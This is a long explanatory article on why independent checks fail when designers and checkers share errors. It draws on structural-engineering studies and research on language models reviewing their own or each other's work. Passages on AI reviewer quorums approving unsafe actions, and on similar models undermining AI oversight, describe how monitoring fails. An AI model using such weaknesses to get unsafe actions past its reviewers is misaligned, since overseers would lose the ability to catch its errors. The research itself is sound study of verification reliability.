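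Further checks keep reducing how often everyone is wrong, because shared difficulty puts no lower limit on it. A third engineer in the example would reduce these cases from 25.4 to 12.5 per 1,000, and a fourth would halve the number again, because each has an even chance of being wrong on a hard task. But the number falls more slowly than it would if errors were independent. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee considered reasonable, it would take seventeen.

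If more than half of all engineers would get a task wrong, adding voters to a majority vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Adding a competent checker to a design check does not have this effect, because one justified objection is enough to stop the design.

Difficulty depends on the people as well as the task, so it can change. An ambiguous clause in a design code is hard until somebody rewrites it or explains it in a training course. People may also recognise the hard parts. When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the problem had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. A design team could use such answers to decide where to focus its checking.

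### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both people come from the same population and work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed them to use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if tasks that are hard with one method tend to be hard with the other. If they tend to be easy with the other, the covariance is negative and the two methods fail together less often than independent checkers would.

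Suppose one engineer uses method A from the example above, with its 100 hard tasks in 1,000, and the other uses method B, which has the same average error rate but a different 100 hard tasks. On each set of 100, one engineer fails half the time and the other only 2% of the time, which gives one joint failure. The remaining 800 tasks add 0.3 joint failures. In total, both engineers are wrong on about 2.3 tasks in 1,000, compared with 4.6 if their errors were independent and 25.4 when they use the same method.

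The same formula can describe a review if θB(x) is the probability that the reviewer misses an error on task x. A reviewer may be good at spotting errors on tasks that are hard to design, which again lowers the overlap. Both versions of the formula give a reason for the checker to use a different method from the designer, as well as being a different person. For example, if the designer used a detailed computer model, the checker might check by hand that the forces balance.

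Littlewood and colleagues report that when the programs from Virginia and Irvine were treated as products of two methods, their covariance was positive. A comparison with another set of programs gave a negative covariance, but they call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. They do expect two methods to differ at least somewhat in what they make difficult, so at equal average reliability, a pair of programs built with different methods should do better than a pair built with the same one, even if it is less reliable than it would be with independent failures.

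A large enough loss of reliability cancels the gain from separation, as it does with a different but weaker model. Separation also limits communication. Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 airliner because they would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the system engineers. That communication guards against errors in the requirements, which every version would otherwise inherit. Similarly, if a design checker is kept entirely apart from the designer, they may fail to learn from each other that the brief is wrong.

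### How many errors structural checkers find

Structural engineers have no experiment on the scale of Knight and Leveson's. The closest work comes from Mark Stewart and Robert Melchers in Australia, who studied checking in the 1980s. For *Human error in structural reliability IV* (1985), they gave practising structural engineers a set of calculations for the wind load on a low-rise frame, containing several planted errors. They compared the engineers' success at finding each error with its size, its effect on the design and the time spent on the check. The mathematical models of checking then in use were too simple to fit the results.

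Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, extended this to three kinds of check: self-checking, detailed checks by an independent person, and quicker overview checks. The data on self-checking came from undergraduates who reassessed their own examination answers, and the data on the other two came from surveys of practising engineers. Stewart and Melchers proposed new models for all three, based on the size of the error, time and experience, but described the data as limited and the results as preliminary.

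The share of planted errors that engineers overlook is close to the ordinary miss rate q, because the experimenter chooses those errors. An experiment needs natural errors to measure β as well, which means one engineer makes the errors in the course of the work and another then checks for them.

Stewart later used measured error rates to simulate a whole design. In *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (1992), a computer repeatedly worked through the eleven steps of designing a concrete beam and inserted errors at random. The average error rates were 1.3% for a single arithmetic operation or reading a value from a table, and 2% for reading a chart. The simulated designer rechecked the work whenever a result looked unreasonable, such as a beam less than half or more than one and a half times the correct depth.

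| Type of step | Errors per design before self-correction | Errors per design after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.205 | 0.027 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 0.018 | 0.002 | 88% |
| Reading a value from a table | 0.050 | 0.035 | 30% |
| Choosing reinforcing bars from a table | 0.012 | 0.012 | 1% |
| All | 0.285 | 0.076 | 73% |

A designer who misplaces a decimal point gets an absurd beam and looks again, but one who reads the neighbouring value in a table usually gets a plausible beam. Table-reading errors made up about a fifth of all errors before designers corrected their own work and more than three fifths of those that remained. An independent checker therefore receives work from which the designer has already removed the obvious errors. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that their programs had many faults in common because testing removes one-off slips more readily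 than shared misconceptions.

Stewart's figures are too favourable to self-checking in one respect. He treated all errors as independent and concentrated on slips, so a simulated designer who repeats a step is no more likely to make the same error again. A real designer who has misunderstood which load applies will go back to the same table and choose the same wrong value.

Estimates of how much a second person's check helps also come mostly from simulations. De Haan (2012), in *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering*, modelled the design of a concrete beam in an office building. Normal supervision, in which a colleague looks at the work, made structural failure 2.4 to 4.0 times less likely than self-checking alone. *Error control in member design*, a simulation of the design of a steel roof beam, found that two separate checks are often enough to virtually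 eliminate structural failures from human error. Checks that caught 60% to 90% of errors gave the greatest benefit.

A second check helps much less when both checkers find the same errors hard to spot. If two checkers each catch 60% of errors and miss the rest independently, 16 errors in 100 get past both. Now suppose half the errors are easy to spot, with a 90% chance of detection by each checker, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Each checker still catches 60% on average, but 25 errors in 100 get past both, almost all of them hard ones.

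Outside engineering, the benefit of a second person is sometimes hard to demonstrate. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. According to Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy, a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer medication errors or less harm than single checking. Researchers distinguish independent double checks, in which each person verifies the medicine separately, from primed ones, in which the first person shares information that could bias the second. A hospital may record both as the same procedure.

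These studies don't support a single miss rate for human design checks, but they suggest that the 10% used for the independent checker in the earlier examples is optimistic unless the check is careful and the errors are ordinary. A same-model check that misses a third of errors might be little worse than normal office supervision, but much worse than a full recalculation by another firm.

### The Florida International University bridge

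Some errors get past a second firm for a reason unrelated to shared difficulty. On 15 March 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami and killed six people. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation report in 2019.

The bridge was a concrete truss, with diagonal members connecting the walkway to a canopy above it. At the northern end, the last diagonal pushed against the walkway with a large horizontal force, and the connection between them had to keep the diagonal from sliding. The design firm, FIGG Bridge Engineers, underestimated the force and overestimated the strength of the connection. Cracks appeared there and grew after the contractor moved the span into place. The connection gave way while workers were retightening steel rods inside the diagonal.

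Florida required an independent review of a bridge this complex, and FIGG hired another firm, Louis Berger, to do it. Unlike the British rules, Florida's required the reviewer to verify the design with different programs and processes. Louis Berger built its own computer model, but only of the finished bridge. It certified the design without analysing the connections between the members or the stages of construction, although the span had to stand alone during one stage and the failures that led to the Merrison inquiry had also happened during erection. The reviewing engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections, but that the budget and time agreed with the designer did not allow for it.

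The Safety Board concluded that FIGG's calculation errors caused the collapse and that Louis Berger's inadequate review contributed to it. It also found that Louis Berger lacked the state qualification to review this type of bridge.

Louis Berger's review failed because its scope was too narrow. The firm never calculated the strength of the connection, so nobody knows whether its engineer would have repeated FIGG's errors, and the case doesn't show that two firms can make the same mistake. Even a brilliant reviewer with an entirely different background would have missed the error if they had examined only the members of the finished bridge.

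The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Suppose that 20 of 100 design errors lie in parts of the work that the checker has no instruction to examine. A same-model checker with β = 0.3 and q = 0.10 misses these 20 and about 30 of the other 80. A fully independent checker would miss only 8 of the 80, but it would still miss the 20 unless its instructions were widened to cover those parts of the work.

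An investigator can tell a scope problem from a shared error by changing one thing at a time. If the same checker finds the error when asked to analyze the connection, the scope of the original check was the problem. If the checker does that analysis and still arrives at the designer's wrong answer, while an equally competent person or model gets it right, a shared error is the more likely explanation. The distinction is easy to miss with a language model, because a request to "check this calculation" leaves out anything the designer forgot, such as the drifting snow in the earlier example.

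## How an error passes from designer to checker in the same model

A language model can check the right part of a calculation and still miss an error it made as the designer. The remedy depends on how the error reached both roles. A fresh session removes an assumption left over from an earlier conversation, but not an error that comes from the model's weights. A different model may avoid that error because its weights are different, but it still reads the same wrong figure if the mistake is in the brief.

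### Four causes of shared errors

The model's weights may encode a fact wrongly, such as a clause in a building code. American codes usually multiply a floor's own weight by 1.2, where the Eurocodes use 1.35. If the weights encode 1.2 as the Eurocode factor, the design load on the office beam in the earlier example comes out as 25.65 kN/m instead of 27.45 kN/m, and every session that takes the factor from the weights produces the same low figure.

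A model may also tend to frame a problem in a particular way. Steel beams often connect to one side of a column, so their load acts off-centre and bends the column. A model that can explain this when asked may still treat the column as centrally loaded in a routine calculation. The designer and the checker then both leave out the bending, even though every line on the sheet is correct.

Anchoring means that early information has too much influence on later judgements. Suppose an engineer mentions at the start of a session that the ground behind a retaining wall will drain freely, so the model ignores water pressure. A later drawing leaves out the drain. If the model reviews the wall in the same session, the engineer's remark is still in the text it is working from, and the model may ignore water pressure again.

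The designer and checker may also share a brief, a retrieved document or a tool that is wrong. If a company's document store gives both of them the soil report for a neighbouring site, both will size the foundation for the wrong ground.

A chance slip, such as copying 27.45 as 24.75, has no such cause, so a second run will probably not repeat it. The table shows which remedies should work, depending on how the error arises.

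| Cause of the error | Fresh session | New prompt | Different model | Different source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief in the weights | No | Rarely | Often | Yes, if the checker reads the correct fact there |
| Habitual framing | No | Yes, if it raises the missing question | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Anchoring on the conversation | Yes | Partly | Yes, if it does not receive the conversation | Sometimes |
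| Faulty brief, document or tool | No | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Chance slip | Usually | Usually | Usually | Not needed |

A new prompt can correct a model's habit of overlooking a question only if the prompt's author has thought of that question. An engineer who asks whether the beam loads the column off-centre will probably get the right answer, but has already done the difficult part of the check by thinking to ask.

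### Errors that recur in every run

Asking a model the same question many times can separate chance slips from recurring errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's most likely answer and drew 15 more at random. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, and inconsistent if their meanings varied.

In tests of nine models from the Qwen and Llama families on trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. This resembles the earlier case in which a better designer makes fewer chance slips but just as many shared errors.

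The models were also worse at recognising their self-consistent errors than their inconsistent ones. Tan and colleagues asked four models whether their own answers were true and scored the replies by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is rated above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored between 0.67 and 0.85 for inconsistent errors, but only between 0.53 and 0.75 for self-consistent ones. A method that looks for disagreement between repeated answers scored at least 0.82 for inconsistent errors and at most 0.54 for self-consistent ones, as one would expect when the answers all agree.

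Self-consistent errors were largely specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This supports using a different model to catch errors that come from false beliefs, but the figure covers only one pair of models, and the second was much larger. It also counts only questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer in every sample, so a looser test would find more overlap. Tan and colleagues did not establish what causes self-consistent errors, although they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Their test cannot distinguish a false belief from a habitual framing, because both can produce the same wrong answer every time.

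A new prompt often fails to remove a recurring error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses results from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and asked OpenAI models each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of the GPT-4.1 results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement results.

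On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, so having different people word the prompts did not correct these errors. "Confidently wrong" means that at least 80% of its answers agreed and at most 30% were right. But only two or three participants tried each question on average, and they may have shared code, so a wider range of prompts might have corrected some of the errors. Ding also found that part of the agreement came from the position of the answer options, which has no equivalent in a structural calculation.

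Prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step did help. Among the answers on which the model mostly agreed with itself, 28% were wrong with this prompt, compared with 39% with a plain prompt.

Leading models now write out such reasoning by default before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested how this affects repeated errors, using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning on the same weights. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, and Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched.

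Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five question sets. On one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. This may be because the model gets only the hardest questions wrong when it reasons, and wrong answers to those questions tend to be the same. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. The increase remained in all nine comparisons with enough data.

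The models also made far fewer errors when they reasoned. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Reasoning can therefore still reduce the number of errors that go undetected in a recalculation, even though the engineer is less likely to see a disagreement when both sessions are wrong. Suppose that two sessions without reasoning are both wrong on 20 of 100 tasks, and that their wrong results match 38% of the time. About 8 errors then go undetected. If reasoning reduces the 20 tasks to 7 and raises the match rate to 51%, about 4 errors go undetected.

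### Errors in the model's own output

A model may fail to correct an error in its own answer even when it has the knowledge to do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the first part of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. The question and the error were identical in both versions, so missing knowledge could not explain a difference in the results.

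Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. A value of 0 means that the position makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own answer. On school-level word problems, models recovered from 88% of the errors in the user's message and 18% of those in their own answers. These rates give a blind spot of 1 − 0.18/0.88, or about 80%.

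The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models that answered without separate reasoning. The three question sets ranged from sums such as 1 + 1 to long mathematical solutions containing errors that language models had made. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the word problems, it raised the models' accuracy from 18% to 80%, while "But" and "However" raised it to about 60%. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but seldom did so without a cue.

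Tsui traced this blind spot to the examples developers use in training. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contained no correction words, because people usually write and prefer answers that are right from the start. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 correction words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

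Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Qwen3-32B recovered from about 5% of the errors in its own answers without reasoning and 89% with it. On two of the three question sets, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 recovered slightly more often from errors in its own answers than from errors in the user's message, so its blind spot was negative. The 64.5% average is therefore a poor estimate for current models that reason before they answer.

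The test also differs from a design check because nobody asked the models to look for errors. An engineer who writes "check this calculation" already gives the model a cue to reconsider, much as the word "Wait" does.

The results for natural errors are more relevant to β. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Most planted errors are mistakes that the model would not have made itself, so it often has the knowledge to correct them. A natural error is more likely to come from a gap or a false belief in the weights, which remains when the error is moved to another message. The percentages may understate what a checker could do, because a design check needs only a justified objection, while Tsui counted a model as successful only if it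 found the right answer.

Where finished work appears in a conversation can also affect how more recent models rate it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write corrections to computer programs and rate how likely each was to be right. Tests showed which corrections worked. When the model saw its work in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from faulty corrections almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the work appeared in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. At 0.89, a faulty correction gets a better rating than a working one in about 11 of 100 random pairs, compared with 1 in 100 in a new conversation.

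The ratings of faulty corrections rose the most. Simply telling a model that it had written the work had little effect, and letting it reason for longer did not consistently remove the bias. This is compatible with Tsui's result for reasoning models, because a model can be good at revising an answer while working on it and still judge the finished answer too generously.

### The effect of a fresh session on a review

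Both experiments suggest that the checker should start in a fresh session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, consisting of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, and the same model then reviewed the work under four conditions, three times each.

Song scored the reviews by recall, the share of planted errors that a review found, and precision, the share of its findings that matched a planted error. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but its statistical tests used only the first of the three runs. In that run, review in the fresh session scored 37.2% and review in the original session scored 25.7%.

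Song re-examined the records and corrected this claim in the second version of the paper. In one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the program that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced those findings, and so excluded the run. The table gives the corrected averages.

| Review by the same model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
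|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, with the work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

With the doubtful run excluded, the fresh session's advantage shrank to 1.5 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). If the two kinds of review were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. In the second run, the original session did better, with 28.6% against 25.0%. The fresh session's overall advantage would have been significant if the doubtful run had been included.

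The two reviews missed almost the same share of the planted errors, 73% in the fresh session and 72% in the original session. The small difference in F1 came from precision, since the fresh session reported fewer findings that matched no planted error. Some of those unmatched findings may have been real defects that nobody had planted.

A second review in the original session did worse than a review in a fresh session, a difference that remained significant after the correction (p = 0.004). An engineer who wants the model to check again would therefore do better to open a new session than to ask again in the old one. But the fresh session did not help when the model also received the original request. It then scored 23.8%, below the 27.1% of a first review in the original session. The best condition in the experiment left out the request, so it is not available to a structural checker who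 recalculates from the brief.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Only the reviewer in the original session saw the request, so the experiment changed both the session and the information the reviewer had. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, but the scoring program compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, so it may have missed some errors that these reviews found. All the errors were planted, so the miss rates are close to q.

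In a later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song reused these reviews, added others by different models and compared which errors each review found. If one review finds errors A and B and another finds B and C, they share one error out of three, an overlap of 33%. The average overlap between fresh-session and original-session reviews was 60%. Reviews under identical conditions overlapped by 52% to 62%, so removing the conversation made no visible difference to which errors the reviews found. Reviews by different models overlapped less, by 37% to 46%.

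The best single run of fresh-session reviews found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and adding a second run raised the total to at most 64. Chance therefore affects what a checker notices as well as what a designer gets wrong, but the two runs together still missed more than half of the errors.

A fresh session is easy to start, and Khullar and colleagues give a good reason to use one when the model has to approve its own work. Song's results do not justify treating the new session as an independent check. Removing the conversation can prevent anchoring, but a misremembered load factor is just as likely to go uncaught in the new session.

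### Faulty briefs, documents and tools

The most direct remedy for a misremembered fact is to give the checker a reliable source. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research published up to May 2024 and found no convincing evidence that models could correct their own work on general tasks when only prompted to do so. Models did succeed when they had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program they had written. They had more trouble finding errors than repairing them. Models have improved greatly since then, but outside information can still correct a false belief that every session would otherwise repeat.

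For a structural calculation, the outside source may be the text of the design code or an ordinary calculation program. As Kamoi and colleagues point out about search engines, a source that helps with the correction could also have helped with the first answer. A firm will usually give the designer and the checker the same documents and programs. This prevents many errors from the model misremembering, but it makes both roles depend on the same source. If the document store contains a superseded edition of the code, the designer and the checker will both apply the old clause, and both can quote it accurately.

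Replacing the checker with a different model does not solve this problem. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) examined groups of AI reviewers that vote on whether to carry out an action, such as deleting a database. In its simulations, two of three reviewers had to approve the action, and one source of information was faulty. The simulations compared three copies of one model with three different models, and a single shared source with separate ones.

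| Reviewers | Source of information | Unsafe actions approved, two votes needed | Unsafe actions approved, three votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | Shared and faulty | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three different models | Shared and faulty | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Three copies of one model | Separate, one faulty | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three different models | Separate, one faulty | 6.7% | 0.1% |

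A short calculation shows where these figures come from. In the simulation, a reviewer who received the faulty information wrongly approved the action with a probability of about 0.9. With a shared source, all three reviewers received it, and the probability that at least two approved was

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972.

Requiring all three reviewers to approve is closer to a design check, but an unsafe action still passed with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. With separate sources, only one reviewer received the faulty information, so an unsafe action passed only if other reviewers made unrelated mistakes.

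Separate sources also made the fault easier to notice. Reviewers with separate sources disagreed in about 91% of the faulty cases, compared with about 26% for reviewers who shared one. Adding more reviewers who used the same source did not help. In another simulation, where seven reviewers shared a faulty source and an action needed four approvals, all the unsafe actions passed.

He and Yu simulated the reviewers for these results instead of using real language models. Their program decided by a random draw whether each reviewer failed, and it gave different models no better chance of spotting the fault than copies of the same one. The first two rows of the table are similar because of these assumptions. The simulation also left out faults in the models themselves when it compared the four groups, so it does not show that using different models is pointless. A real checker might notice that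 a soil strength is implausible for the area, and some models would be better at this than others. He and Yu designed 120 tasks to test real models but reported no results from them.

The simulation shows what happens when a faulty figure looks plausible to every reader. A second model that receives only the wrong soil report cannot tell that the report describes the neighbouring site. The checker needs information that reached the project by another path, such as the original borehole records with their map coordinates. Where the brief lists a file store as an office, someone has to ask the client what the room is for.

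Two documents can draw on the same source, so He and Yu trace each reviewer's information back to its origin and find the smallest number of faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve an unsafe action. For example, if the soil report and the foundation drawings both take their soil strength from one laboratory test, a mistake in that test is enough to mislead both a designer who uses the report and a checker who uses the drawings.

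## How often language models make the same errors

The argument against a same-model check depends on the assumption that models with the same weights make the same errors. Researchers can test this by giving several models the same tasks and comparing their failures. They also need results for unrelated models as a baseline, to separate errors caused by shared weights from errors on tasks that are hard for any model.

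### Three ways to count shared errors

Suppose a designer and a checker each answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, and each gets 200 wrong. They are both wrong on 120 questions, and on 70 of these they choose the same wrong option. A researcher can describe the overlap in three ways:

- There are 120 joint failures, questions that both models get wrong.
- There are 70 matching errors, questions on which both give the same wrong answer.
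- There are 80 excess joint failures. If their failures were independent, models with these accuracies would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40 questions, and the actual number is 80 higher.

Matching errors matter most in a recalculation, where an engineer compares two results. The comparison exposes 130 of the designer's 200 errors. In 80 of these the checker is right, and in the other 50 the checker is wrong in a different way. The remaining 70 errors go undetected because the two results match.

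Two weak models often fail together just because each fails often, so it is useful to compare pairs of models by how far their joint failures exceed the number expected if they failed independently. This excess does not show what causes the joint failures. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function predicts an excess even between engineers who work independently, because some inputs are harder than others.

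### Matching errors among more than 350 models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score. HuggingFace's leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm leaderboard supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

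On Helm, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than random choices would.

Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. An engineering firm could choose such a pair in good faith, believing the models to be different.

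However, random choice is a low baseline. A good multiple-choice question includes a wrong option that matches a common mistake, and people choose it too. A structural question might offer 82 kNm, the result of using wL²/12 for a beam on simple supports. Two engineers who both get the question wrong will probably both choose 82, so part of the 60% would remain if people took the test.

Kim and colleagues then looked at which pairs matched most often, using a regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. The last row of the table is the sum of their three estimates of accuracy's effect.

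| Characteristic of the pair | Change in matching rate, HuggingFace | Change in matching rate, Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. The rate was about 62% for two such models from the same company and about 74% for two highly accurate models from different companies. The best models from two companies may therefore make more similar errors than two mediocre models from one company. These estimates are for pairs of different models, some closely related, and do not measure how often two copies of one model would give the same wrong answer.

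Kim and colleagues also used the same data to mark models against another model's answers, which is similar to checking a design by recalculation. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same error. The overstatement was often largest for models from the same company as the one that supplied the key. The marking also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong when the key was wrong. In an engineering office, those disagreements would be false alarms that somebody would have to spend time resolving.

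### Wrong answers shared by GPT-4.1 and Claude

Ding, whose study of repeated answers appeared in the previous section, also compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, each with four options. Ding took each model's most frequent answer and counted how often these answers matched on questions that both models got wrong.

Ding used a stricter baseline than random choice. Models tend to choose some answer positions more than others. GPT-4.1, for example, seldom chose option D, whatever it contained. Two models with similar position biases would sometimes choose the same wrong answer for that reason alone. Ding therefore shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserved how often the model chose each letter but removed any link to the content. The expected rates in the table come from this shuffling.

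| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Matching rate | Expected rate | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

Shuffled answers matched as often as Haiku's and GPT-4.1's actual answers in only 0.3% of trials, so answer positions probably don't explain the matches. The evidence is weaker for Opus, the strongest of the three, and the sample is so small that one more match would have raised its figure from 50% to 58%. Both models usually gave the same wrong answer each time they attempted the question, so these were not hesitant guesses.

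All four models were marked wrong on six of the 46 questions, but some of these may be errors in the test. On one question, the answer key gives B and every model chose D. If D is correct, the study counted four correct answers as a shared error.

### Similarity beyond chance

The matching rate covers only the questions that both models get wrong, so it leaves out how often that happens. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that uses all the questions and corrects for accuracy. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

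CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ and questions with m options, this is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

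In the example with 1,000 questions, both models are right on 720 and give the same wrong answer on 70, so the observed agreement is 0.79. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 0.653, and CAPA is (0.79 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.39. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means complete agreement.

An older measure, error consistency, checks only whether both models are right or both are wrong. In this example it is 0.5 whether the models give the same wrong answer in all 120 joint failures or in none of them. CAPA would be 0.54 if all the wrong answers matched and 0.19 if none did. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that choose A with 99% and 51% confidence count as less similar than two that are equally sure.

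Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar by this measure as the models became more capable. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with their simpler matching rate. If the trend continues, the errors left in the best models' work will be those that another excellent model is most likely to repeat.

Part of the trend may come from the tests. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions. Those 20 make up 7% of the errors of a model marked wrong on 300 questions, but half the errors of a model marked wrong on only 40. Two very accurate models will both give the true answer to such a question, and this will be recorded as a matching error. Accurate models also fail mainly on very hard questions, where one wrong answer may be especially tempting. CAPA corrects for accuracy, but not for wrong keys, tempting options or differences in difficulty.

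Even when a larger share of errors match, fewer may get past a recalculation if the total number of errors falls enough, as in Althoubi's tests of reasoning.

### An experiment that replaced one of two models

Leaderboards can show which models make similar errors, but the models differ in many ways at once. An experimenter can isolate the effect of sharing a model by keeping one model fixed and replacing the other. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) did this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* with pairs of agents, which are models that carry out tasks under a set of rules.

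The tasks came from retail and finance and included adding up orders, applying a refund policy, checking transactions against a limit and inserting a required disclaimer. Agent A worked on a task and handed its output to agent B, and each had to satisfy its own rules. An ordinary program, rather than a language model, decided whether they had. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded their hypotheses and methods before they collected the main results.

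Agent A always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights. Agent B ran Mistral Small, Ministral from the same company (8 billion weights), or Gemma 3 from Google (12 billion weights). Each of the three arms of the experiment had 6,000 tasks.

| Model for agent B | Both failed | Only A failed | Only B failed | Neither failed | Both failed, as a share of tasks that either failed | Log odds ratio |
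|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% | 6.66 |
| Same company | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% | 4.88 |
| Different company | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.5% | 4.67 |

Two copies of Mistral Small both failed on 36.3% of all tasks. If each had failed just as often but independently of the other, both would have failed on 14.6%.

The odds ratio compares agent B's odds of failing after agent A fails with its odds after A succeeds. In the same-model arm, B failed 2,177 times and succeeded 189 times after A failed, for odds of 11.5 to 1. After A succeeded, B failed 52 times and succeeded 3,582 times, for odds of 0.0145 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore about 790. Bhardwaj and colleagues report its natural logarithm, with a small correction for low counts. This value would be 0 if the failures were independent.

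Replacing agent B's model with either alternative clearly reduced the log odds ratio. There was no reliable difference between the two alternatives, whose log odds ratios were 4.88 and 4.67 (difference 0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55). Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that failures would overlap less with a model from another company than with one from the same company, and they report that this prediction failed.

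Ministral, the same-company model, has the lowest share of joint failures with agent A in the table because it was worse at the tasks. It failed on 757 tasks that A had completed, and these failures increase the total by which the joint failures are divided. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the odds ratio to compare the arms because it is less sensitive to such differences in ability.

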